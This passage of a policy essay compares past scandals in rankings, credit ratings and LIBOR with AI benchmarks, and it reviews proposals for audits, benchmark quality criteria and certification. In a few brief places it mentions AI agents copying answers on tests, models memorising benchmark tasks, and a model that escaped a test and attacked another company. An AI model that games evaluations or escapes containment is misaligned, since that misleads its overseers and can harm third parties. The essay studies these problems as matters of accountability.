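The buyer's claim against the leaderboard's publisher would be much weaker. The buyer has no contract with the publisher beyond the website's terms of use and is one of many readers. The score was also accurate for the version that voters saw. The buyer's best argument would be that the publisher knew the model was a special version and listed it under a name that suggested otherwise. If the publisher did not know the version was special, the claim would probably fail.

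Others might have better claims than the buyer. A rival pushed down to third place could sue the developer under the Lanham Act if it could prove lost sales. The FTC or a state attorney general could act without proving that the developer meant to deceive anyone. Shareholders could sue if the developer was publicly traded and its share price fell when the truth came out, but they would have to prove intent or recklessness.

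Under Arena's current rules for listing a score before release, the developer would also have had to confirm in writing that the two versions were identical. A false confirmation would help the buyer prove fraud against the developer, but it would make the buyer's case against Arena harder, since Arena could show that it had asked for the confirmation.

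## How publishers of ratings in other fields were made answerable

Someone harmed by a wrong AI score would struggle to win a case against its publisher. Publishers of ratings in older fields once seemed almost as safe from lawsuits. The World Bank, the credit rating agencies and the banks behind LIBOR, an interest rate used worldwide, produced influential numbers for years before anyone held them accountable for mistakes or manipulation. Employees, journalists and public investigators usually contributed more to this than lawsuits by people who had relied on the numbers.

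### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked up to 190 countries by how easy they made it to run a firm. Local lawyers and other experts reported the steps, time and cost a hypothetical firm would face in tasks such as registering or getting electricity. The Bank combined ten such topics into one rank. India, Russia and Peru all announced a policy goal of improving their rank, according to Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021).

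Davis and colleagues report that the World Bank also used five of the ten Doing Business topics as guides when it scored countries for aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation used Doing Business in two of its six tests of economic freedom, and a country had to score above the median on at least three of the six to qualify for a grant.

In October 2017, the draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. China had improved, but countries near it had improved more. Chinese officials had been complaining for months, and the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report the Bank commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, describes how the Bank's leaders responded.

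Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff recalculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff next considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of an average, but the same change would have raised other countries too. A small group then reopened the data and changed three entries that seemed open to "reasonable question". One change gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. The three changes together raised China's score by nearly a point, enough to put it back in 78th place.

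The 2020 edition had similar problems. Staff altered Saudi Arabia's data to move it ahead of Jordan, which the team's draft had named the most improved country. The Bank was then selling Saudi Arabia advice, some of it on matters that Doing Business measured. Employees told the investigators that such contracts could look like payment for a better rank. Arena's paid services invite the same suspicion. Azerbaijan lost nearly two points because Simeon Djankov, the senior manager responsible, doubted its reforms, although his team had checked the data and confirmed most of the reforms.

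Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, after Djankov had left. Many said they had feared retaliation, and some on short contracts worried about losing the right to stay in the United States. They also had few written rules to cite when a manager ordered a change. Outsiders had criticised the ranking's method for years (Bretton Woods Project, *Global civil society achieves significant victory*, 2021), but only insiders could show that someone had changed the data. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer says he had expressed deep concern about how easy the rankings were to manipulate.

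The World Bank (2020) published corrections for four countries that December, along with the findings of an internal audit. On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) released the WilmerHale report and ended the ranking. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said in a statement published by the IMF (2021) that she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. The fund's board kept her in office, saying its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*). The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. The consequences were therefore much clearer for the ranking than for the people who had run the Bank.

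Ending it also had a drawback. Conversable Economist points out that readers lost both the rankings and the details that showed exactly why a country had scored badly.

The replacement, Business Ready, has no overall score. The World Bank publishes results for ten topics and three broader areas, and sorts countries into five equal groups within each. It surveys firms as well as experts, publishes the detailed data with tools for repeating the calculations, and keeps a record of changes. Governments can fill in the questionnaires, but the Bank uses their answers only to check the private experts' answers. The project also has staff who deal with conflicts of interest and improper pressure.

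These changes address most of what went wrong in 2017. Anyone can now repeat the Bank's calculations, though this wouldn't expose false data that staff entered before publication. Lawder's *World Bank launches new business climate survey* reports that the first edition, in 2024, covered 50 economies, and the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* covers 101. It is too early to tell whether the safeguards would withstand a determined complaint from a major shareholder.

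Dropping the overall rank has worked less well, because other people have reinstated it. Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires* gives Rwanda first place in Africa and a "global score" of 67.94, the average of the country's three published scores (72.54, 59.81 and 71.47). The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026) reports that a Philippine official also welcomed his country's 53rd place out of 101.

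### University rankings

The U.S. News rankings influence where applicants spend tens of thousands of dollars, but for a long time the magazine relied heavily on figures the universities supplied.

Temple University's business school gave U.S. News false data for its rankings. *Former Temple Business School Dean Sentenced to Over One Year in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Pennsylvania, describes a scheme in which the dean, Moshe Porat, and two colleagues misreported how many students had taken an admissions test, how much work experience students had and what share studied part-time. U.S. News ranked the school's online MBA first for four years in a row, and its part-time MBA rose from 53rd to 7th. The government estimated that the school gained nearly $40 million in tuition from additional students, according to Justia's *United States v. Porat* (2023).

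The school's own administrators disclosed the false test data to U.S. News in 2018. Porat lost his job, and in 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiracy and wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and a $250,000 fine. TaxProf Blog (2022) reports that his two colleagues got probation.

Two of Porat's arguments on appeal would matter to anyone who gave false data to a ranking. The first was that the party deceived must also be the party defrauded, because he had lied to U.S. News but students had paid. The appeals court held that the two need not be the same, as ArentFox Schiff's *“Convergence” Element of Wire Fraud On Thin Ice?* explains. He also argued that the students lost nothing because they got the good education they had paid for. In May 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in another case, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett writing that "the wire fraud statute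 is agnostic about economic loss". The Court declined to hear Porat's appeal the following month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Supreme Court won’t review the fraud conviction of former dean of Temple* (2025). Porat still says he was blamed for a subordinate's misdeeds.

In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia University, compared the figures behind Columbia's second place in the U.S. News national ranking with other records and found that many didn't match. Columbia had reported that about 83% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but later corrected the figure to 57%. U.S. News removed Columbia from that year's ranking and placed it 18th in the next. Columbia stopped taking part in the undergraduate ranking in 2023, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $9 million to settle a class action by students, while denying wrongdoing.

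In both cases the university faced the consequences, though U.S. News had printed the false figures and apparently not caught them. Pressure from law schools did more to change the magazine's methods. In November 2022 Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would stop supplying data, and dozens of others followed. They objected mainly to how the ranking treated financial aid and graduates who went into public-interest work. Within two months U.S. News promised to rely on data that schools must already give their accreditor, reduce the weight of reputation surveys, and give more credit for public-interest fellowships.

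The boycott produced better-checked data and a somewhat different formula, but U.S. News continued to rank the schools that had withdrawn, including Yale, which shared first place in the next edition.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA the best. Before 2008 many laws and investment rules depended on these grades. A bank could hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and many pension funds could buy little else. The company selling the bonds normally paid for the rating. It could also ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous one, a practice called ratings shopping.

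Credit rating agencies gave AAA grades to securities built from risky mortgages. In a simple version, junior investors own 20% of a pool of loans and absorb its losses first, while AAA investors own the other 80%. If the pool loses 10%, the AAA investors lose nothing. If it loses 30%, they lose an eighth of their money. The AAA grade is reasonable only if losses above 20% are very unlikely, and the agencies badly underestimated the risk that many borrowers would default together. In 2011 the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

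The defaults exposed the failure, and congressional investigators then published internal emails in which analysts worried about losing business. When investors sued, the agencies used an old defence, arguing that a rating is an opinion about the future, which the First Amendment protects like a newspaper editorial.

Courts limited this defence without abolishing it. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings that had gone only to a select group of investors. In 2014, a California appeals court let the state pension fund CalPERS pursue a claim for negligent misrepresentation, and Standard & Poor's later settled for $125 million and Moody's for $130 million. But Ohio's public pension funds lost a similar case in 2012. An Australian court went furthest that year in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial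 Services*, finding Standard & Poor's liable to 13 local councils because no reasonably competent agency would have rated the product AAA. An appeals court agreed in 2014.

The US Department of Justice instead accused Standard & Poor's of defrauding investors by promising independent and objective ratings while letting business interests affect them. The company replied that such promises were too vague for anyone to rely on, but the judge rejected this argument in 2013. Standard & Poor's settled with the department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in 2015 without admitting that it had broken the law.

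Section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier to sue a credit rating agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate what it rated. Other sections created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission to inspect the agencies each year and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. Section 939G ended the agencies' exemption from liability as experts for ratings included in a company's registration statement.

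The agencies responded to Section 939G by refusing to let companies include their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the registration statements for some asset-backed bonds, so part of that market stopped. Within days, the SEC told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and it later extended that permission indefinitely. The stricter liability has therefore had little practical effect.

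The wider evidence on the Act is also discouraging. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after it. After the Act, the agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. This suggests that the agencies protected themselves by rating more pessimistically rather than more accurately. Borrowers still pay for most ratings.

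Since 2013, Article 35a of the European Union's Credit Rating Agencies Regulation has let investors seek damages from an agency that broke one of the regulation's listed rules intentionally or with gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating. The investor must have relied on the rating reasonably and with due care. National law defines several of these terms. Investors have rarely used the article, likely because an outsider would have to present detailed evidence of how the agency broke a rule. Inspections by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which can demand internal records and impose fines, are probably a more serious constraint on agencies.

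### LIBOR and ESG ratings

LIBOR was supposed to measure the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. Mortgages and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars referred to it. Each day a panel of banks submitted estimates of the rate. When the panel had 16 banks, the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight.

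If one of those eight banks raises its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and stays within the middle group, the average rises by 0.005 points. That is worth $125,000 over three months to a trader with $10 billion in contracts. Traders at several banks asked colleagues for such changes. During the 2008 crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates because a high one would have suggested that other banks didn't trust them.

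Journalists at the Wall Street Journal questioned the Libor interest rate in 2008, and regulators then obtained the banks' messages. Barclays agreed to pay about £290 million in June 2012, and fines across the industry eventually reached billions of dollars. Criminal cases were less successful. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Tom Hayes, the best-known trader in the scandal, because the judge had wrongly told the jury that an estimate influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be genuine. Proving that an estimate was dishonest is much harder than proving that a university invented its test data.

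The British government moved LIBOR from the banks' trade association to a regulated administrator and made manipulating it a crime. Regulators later replaced LIBOR, and the last dollar version ended in September 2024. The main dollar replacement, SOFR, is calculated from actual overnight loans. Using actual loans probably did more good than any fine, because a bank would now have to make real trades to move the rate.

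The EU's Benchmarks Regulation of 2016 applied similar principles to other financial benchmarks. Administrators had to publish their methods, manage conflicts of interest, keep records and investigate complaints, and the banks supplying data had to follow a code of conduct. These duties burdened small administrators. Since January 2026, an amendment has limited most of the rules to benchmarks that are especially important or that claim to be climate-friendly.

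Investors use ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, to choose funds and shares, but raters often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores. More than half of the disagreement came from measuring the same quality differently, and very little came from giving the qualities different weights. The two safety raters that disagreed about Anthropic's framework have a similar problem.

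The EU's ESG Ratings Regulation, 2024/3005, requires most commercial raters in the EU to get authorisation from ESMA, disclose their methods and handle complaints. It also restricts them from selling consulting, and they must give a company the chance to point out factual errors before they publish its first rating. It doesn't require raters to agree with each other. Small raters can follow lighter rules for a limited time. The regulation applies from 2 July 2026, so there is little evidence yet of whether it works.

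### Authority, accuracy and the right to contest

Scholars of soft law had considered such duties before most of these reforms. Davis and colleagues count publishers among those who govern, so they ask whether publishers should owe the public the same duties as other governing bodies. They draw on Armin von Bogdandy and Matthias Goldmann, who analysed PISA, the international comparison of schoolchildren's results, as an exercise of public authority.

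The source of an indicator's authority affects who can hold its publisher to account. If a publisher relies on its reputation for expertise, scientists can reduce its power by rejecting its method. This check is weak if the criticism stays in specialist journals while newspapers print the rank.

On accuracy, Davis and colleagues suggest that outsiders could set standards of reliability and validity, and they want publishers to explain their methods and limitations. In 2006 US government auditors criticised the State Department's ranking of countries on human trafficking because the department's reports didn't explain how it had applied its standards to each country. A country that doesn't know the reasons for its grade can't identify a mistake in it.

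The right to contest an indicator has to cover the idea behind it as well as the data. The World Bank's Doing Business report once gave better scores to countries where firms could hire and fire easily. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization (ILO) objected that this put pressure on poor countries to weaken protections for workers. They won support in the US Congress, which passed a law telling the Treasury to press the Bank for change. In April 2009 the Bank stopped using the indicator in its aid assessments and agreed to revise it. The report's successor, Business Ready, now bases many of its labour measures on ILO standards, so the objection had a lasting effect. But Davis and colleagues note that powerful groups are better able to mount such a campaign.

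They saw a possible model in the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reviewed Doing Business in 2008 and criticised it for lacking a systematic way to validate its information. Later events weaken this suggestion, since the Bank's leaders could still get staff to change China's data nine years after that review. A second evaluation came too late to help. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* records that the group sent management a draft eight days before the Bank ended the ranking. An internal evaluator can be a forum in Bovens's sense, but it needs someone willing to act on its findings.

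Davis and colleagues are cautious about regulating publishers because many people contribute to an indicator, which makes it hard to decide who should owe a duty, and because users can switch to an unregulated substitute. They think it may be more useful to educate those who rely on indicators and give the people affected enough technical help to challenge decisions.

### What carries over to AI benchmarks

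The clearest lesson for AI is to check the underlying records. Temple and Columbia reported their own figures, the LIBOR banks reported their own estimates, and readers who saw only the published numbers couldn't detect the problems. U.S. News reduced its risk by using data that schools already have to report, and regulators replaced LIBOR with a rate based on transactions. For an AI score, the closest equivalents are the logs of an agent's runs and a new test by someone other than the developer.

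Porat's conviction also has a fairly direct parallel in AI. A US developer that knowingly gave a leaderboard false information to win customers could face a wire fraud charge, even though it deceived the publisher and took money from the customers. Best-of-N selection would be much harder to prosecute, because the score is real and the rules may allow it. In that respect it resembles the LIBOR estimates more than it does Temple's invented data.

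AI publishers that keep their test questions secret cannot be as open as Business Ready. If Epoch AI released every FrontierMath problem so that outsiders could repeat its calculations, developers could train their models on the problems. In finance, ESMA can inspect a rating agency's confidential records without publishing them. A trusted inspector could examine a private answer key in the same way, but no regulator like ESMA exists for AI benchmarks.

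Courts are too slow to correct an AI score while people are using it. Porat's scheme ended in 2018, but his criminal case did not end until 2025. The Australian councils bought their AAA-rated product in 2006 and won their final appeal in 2014. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro within five months of making it. A court could still compensate someone or deter the next offender. Rules for AI would work better if they applied to the publisher and all its tests, as the EU's financial rules do, than if each new benchmark needed its own approval.

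Large damages are also a better remedy against credit rating agencies than against publishers of AI ratings. Standard & Poor's was able to pay $125 million to one pension fund and stay in business, but that is more than twice what Epoch AI has received from its largest donor since 2022. A university team facing such a risk would probably stop publishing, much as the rating agencies refused to let companies print their ratings. The agencies had other income and the SEC rescued the market within days, whereas nobody would have an obvious reason to rescue a free leaderboard.

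Davis and colleagues mostly had in mind rich institutions measuring poor countries. In AI, the measured companies have more money and often more technical knowledge than the publisher, so they need little help to contest a result. China's dealings with the World Bank are a better comparison, because China could complain repeatedly and in private to people who needed its support, while a small country in the same ranking could not. A right to correct factual errors is still worth having, but an AI publisher should handle corrections in writing and under the same rules for every developer, because otherwise the companies with the most to offer it will get the most attention.

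More competition among publishers may not help much either. Davis and colleagues suggest that governments could pay for rival indicators, which makes sense when one ranking dominates. But AI developers already have hundreds of benchmarks to choose from and can advertise the ones they score well on, much as bond sellers shopped for favorable ratings. Competition between auditors of the same test would be more useful, provided the developer didn't choose the auditor.

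The effort to remove credit ratings from federal rules is easier to apply to AI benchmarks. Errors in ratings did more damage because the rules required so many banks and funds to act on them. Few laws yet depend on an AI benchmark score, so legislators can still avoid repeating this mistake. Developers can reduce the same risk by requiring several kinds of evidence in their safety frameworks before a release, so that one faulty test can't decide it.

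## Proposals for holding AI benchmark publishers and developers to account

Most of the proposals for AI would require someone to publish more, repeat a test or let an outsider check it. Few would make it easier to sue over a bad score. Apart from some recent state laws, nearly all of these measures are still voluntary.

### Quality criteria for benchmarks

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for a good benchmark, based on earlier research and interviews with people who build and use benchmarks. The criteria include explaining how to interpret a score, supplying code that reproduces the published results and naming a person responsible for the benchmark. At least two researchers reviewed each of 24 benchmarks and gave it 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion, with 10 for partly meeting it.

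The benchmarks did worst on implementation, with an average of 6.2 points. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to reproduce the original results, and 14 gave no measure of how much a model's score varies by chance. MMLU came last with 5.5 points, while GPQA got 11.0. Developers reported scores on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

Publishers would have to spend the time and money needed to meet the criteria. Adding a contact address takes minutes, while involving subject experts can be expensive. Error margins would stop readers from taking a tiny lead seriously, and a named contact would make it easier to report a fault. But a benchmark could meet most of the criteria and still have errors in its answer key, because the reviewers examined how each benchmark was built and documented but did not work through the questions.

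### Scoring the risk that a benchmark misleads

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes BenchRisk, a method for estimating how well a benchmark's publisher has guarded against misleading people who use the benchmark to make decisions. The researchers studied the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead, along with 196 precautions.

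Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgement. The scoring starts by assuming that the failure is certain to happen. Each precaution the publisher has taken then reduces the likelihood, the severity or both by a set proportion. The publisher earns points equal to the resulting fall in the product of severity and likelihood.

For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. A publisher that refuses to run tests on demand cuts the likelihood by 70%, from 1 to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so the publisher earns 0.56 points. A further precaution that halved the remaining likelihood would bring the total to 0.68.

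McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each of five areas and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the publisher has dealt with every known risk. One of the areas, longevity, is how well a benchmark withstands repeated use and models being trained on its questions.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Coverage | Consistency | Clarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
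| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI (private) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 |

Twenty-four of the 26 benchmarks scored below 30 for longevity, mainly because academic authors publish their questions so that others can repeat the test. The exceptions are AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test.

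BenchRisk's total scores are less reliable than they look. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 precautions. AILuminate, which ranked first, shares an author with BenchRisk. Publishers will be able to score themselves without supplying evidence, so BenchRisk could itself be gamed. The list of precautions is probably more useful than the scores, because a publisher can work through it before release.

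Requirements like these could drive out small academic publishers. Reuel and colleagues concede that strict criteria may burden researchers with less money and fewer connections. The best solution is to base the requirements on how a benchmark is used. McGregor and colleagues would apply their precautions only to benchmarks meant to inform real-world decisions, and they accept that a test built for research may be better left open. A developer that uses a university team's benchmark in its safety framework can afford to check it. The EU's lighter rules for small ESG raters follow similar reasoning.

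### Audit trails, error reports and version numbers

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, the software researcher Jatin Ganhotra (2026) proposes a simpler rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and what the publisher did about leaks. If part of the benchmark is known to be cleaner, the publisher would also report a separate score for that part.

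If reviewers find 100 faulty tasks in a set of 500, a model that passes 350 tasks, including 320 of the 400 sound ones, would score 70% on the full set and 80% on the sound tasks. Outsiders can't calculate the score on sound tasks for SWE-bench Verified or SWE-Bench Pro from OpenAI's audits because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published its findings without its verdict on each task. Releasing those verdicts would take OpenAI very little work. Listing hidden requirements is trickier, since a published function name may help the next model pass. The publisher would do better to add the name to the task description and treat the result as a new version.

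Ganhotra would apply the same rule to developers' internal benchmarks. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE without explaining what the test contained. Under the rule, a developer would have to document such a test or stop advertising the score.

Reuel and colleagues recommend marking small corrections and giving major revisions a new version number, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. This helps only if people who repeat a score include the version number, so that a reader who sees "52.4% on FrontierMath version 1" has a reason to look for version 2.

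A public list of reported errors would make complaints harder to ignore. The programmer who privately told SWE-Bench Pro's maintainers about unsolvable tasks got no reply. If the list recorded each complaint, its date and the publisher's decision, other users could see which complaints were still unresolved. A deadline for replying would also oblige the publisher to answer, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

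### Duties on developers

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites Meta's 27 private versions of Llama 4 as an example of how control over which results appear can distort a ranking. The most direct remedy is to publish every submitted score, as Singh and colleagues recommended to Arena. This would expose developers' failed experiments and perhaps their unreleased products. Publishing only the number of versions and the spread of their scores would reveal less and still let readers estimate how much of a model's lead is due to luck. Arena has not adopted either rule, and neither would catch a developer that compares its versions privately and submits only the best one.

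Arena has gone further on testing the released version, which it now requires for scores listed before launch. This adds almost no burden for an honest developer. But developers update their models nearly every week, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). A score therefore needs to name the dated version tested, because the model may change afterwards.

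Disclosing the setup takes just as little effort. A developer would state the scaffold, the reasoning setting, the number of runs and any omitted tasks beside the score. Developers already do some of this. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned, in notes in their launch posts, that models may have memorised coding tasks.

A duty to revisit decisions would matter most for safety. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves half of a 100-task test of dangerous biology skills, and its model solves 40. The publisher later discovers that 30 of the tasks reject every correct answer. The model therefore solved 40 of the 70 sound tasks, or 57%, and should have had the safeguards. The developer would need a record of which tests each release depended on and a rule for reopening the decision when one of them changes. It would also have to pay for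 new tests and might have to restrict a product that customers already use. No leading developer appears to have publicly promised to reopen decisions in this way.

### Public and private questions

Anyone can check a benchmark's questions if they are public, as outside researchers did with MMLU, but the answers can then leak into training data. FrontierMath's private problems are less likely to leak, but few people outside Epoch AI could find their many errors.

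Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules, while the design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

The publisher of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly withholds the images in its face recognition tests but publishes its protocols and detailed results. Stanford's HELM, by contrast, publishes almost everything, which lets anyone audit it but also lets developers train on it.

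Truong and colleagues also review economic models of secrecy, most of which support hiding some information. For example, a developer that doesn't know how much each skill will count has a reason to improve all of them. But a fixed hidden test can put some developers at a disadvantage, because others can share their results and work out what it contains. A company that submits many models could presumably work this out alone.

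Keeping questions secret is also harder for AI benchmarks than for school exams. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the publisher has to send the questions there, and the developer, which has the most to gain from knowing them, could keep them.

The proposed division protects against leaks better than against errors. FrontierMath's wrong answers were part of its content, so publishing the design would not have exposed them. Hiding the scoring rules would also make it harder to notice when a grading program accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00".

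Publishers could reduce this problem without releasing live questions. They could number the questions and publish a table of which models passed each one. The Stanford method for finding suspicious questions requires only this table, so outsiders could ask the publisher to check, say, question 214 without reading it. Publishers could also release questions after retiring them. This would be hard for a test like FrontierMath, because replacing a tenth of its 350 problems every three months would take 140 new ones a year, and few people are able to write them.

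### Tests run by a community

*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes PeerBench, a platform that tests models on private questions and later retires them. A contributor writes a test and a scoring program, then submits a digital fingerprint of both, which would reveal any later change. The platform runs the test on every registered model, and at least three reviewers rate the test's quality from −1 to 2. When the platform retires a test, it publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews, and never uses the test for new models again. Contributors and reviewers would put down a deposit that they could lose for misconduct.

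Better tests count for more in a model's score. A test's weight is 0.7 times its quality rating plus 0.3 times a reputation term, which is the contributor's reputation divided by 100, up to a maximum of 2. The weight can't fall below zero. A test rated 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 has a weight of 1.35. But a test that reviewers rate at zero still has a weight of 0.6, or 30% of the maximum, if its contributor's reputation is 200 or more. This part of the formula needs changing, which the proposal allows for.

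PeerBench's reviewers build their reputations by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see one another's ratings. This discourages careless reviewing, but it also penalises a reviewer who notices an error that everyone else missed.

The fairest procedure would test all models at the same time on questions written before their release. PeerBench's online prototype instead tests each model on request, so a developer's later model may have been trained on questions its earlier one received. *Benchmarking is Broken* acknowledges this and describes plans to add joint testing dates. It suggests that NIST or MLCommons could host such a service, funded by modest fees and public money. PeerBench would supplement open benchmarks, which researchers could still use for practice.

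### Independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside experts use confidential records to check developers' claims about safety and security. It sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the minimum for frontier developers. The paper recommends that the leading companies move soon to the second level, where auditors would see more internal information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top level would rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the two highest levels.

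Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true. An audit that relied on a benchmark could therefore expire when the publisher corrected the benchmark. The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so some of them could gain business from the plan.

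Audits can have the same flaws as the tests they use. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that measure what assessors want is still notoriously difficult. An auditor who reruns a test with a wrong answer key will get the same wrong score and make it look more trustworthy.

Many useful checks don't depend on the quality of the test. An auditor can find out whether a published score matches the logs, how many versions the developer tried, whether it released the version it tested and whether an agent copied its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes letting auditors choose their own measures. Audits of developers are therefore a strong remedy for gaming and false reporting, but a weak one for errors in a private benchmark, because someone would have to inspect the publisher's answer key to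 find them.

Illinois has adopted part of the idea by requiring yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The Korea Times opinion article *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026) points out that the law sets up no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against its own rules but have little experience with frontier models. Specialist laboratories have that experience, but many have research ties to the developers.

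California has started by regulating the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register, keep reports for ten years and avoid reviewing their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The new laws don't require any developer to get an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* overstates them.

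### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set AI safety standards. Developers could volunteer to be certified and audited every year by a body of their choice. As an incentive, people harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

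Ball argues that AI will be as basic as electricity, and that nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes committed with its product. Protecting AI developers from liability for misuse would deprive victims of a possible source of compensation. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

The protection would make little difference to most disputes over scores. Consumer protection law would still apply to false advertisements, and a developer would still be liable if its model escaped from a test and attacked another company, as happened to Hugging Face. But certification could make benchmark errors more serious, as legal rules did with errors in credit ratings. If a certifier relied on a faulty safety test, a developer that wrongly passed would gain legal protection as well as good publicity.

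No state appears to have adopted Ball's full proposal. California also created a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, but an audit under that law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability, Mondaq reports. Virginia ordered a study of such a system in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom campaigns for the idea, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in May that would give verified companies what Fathom calls "evidentiary support" in lawsuits.

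Certification also risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Developers could choose the most lenient certifier, as bond sellers did with rating agencies. Ball's main answer is to let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. He also suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff come from the industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in developers.

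These are sensible rules, but the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence because careful developers would lose their protection along with careless ones. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument. The commission would find it easier to act if it could also suspend a single certificate. Assigning certifiers to developers would more directly prevent developers from shopping around, but it would remove the competition that Ball hopes will produce better ways of regulating AI.
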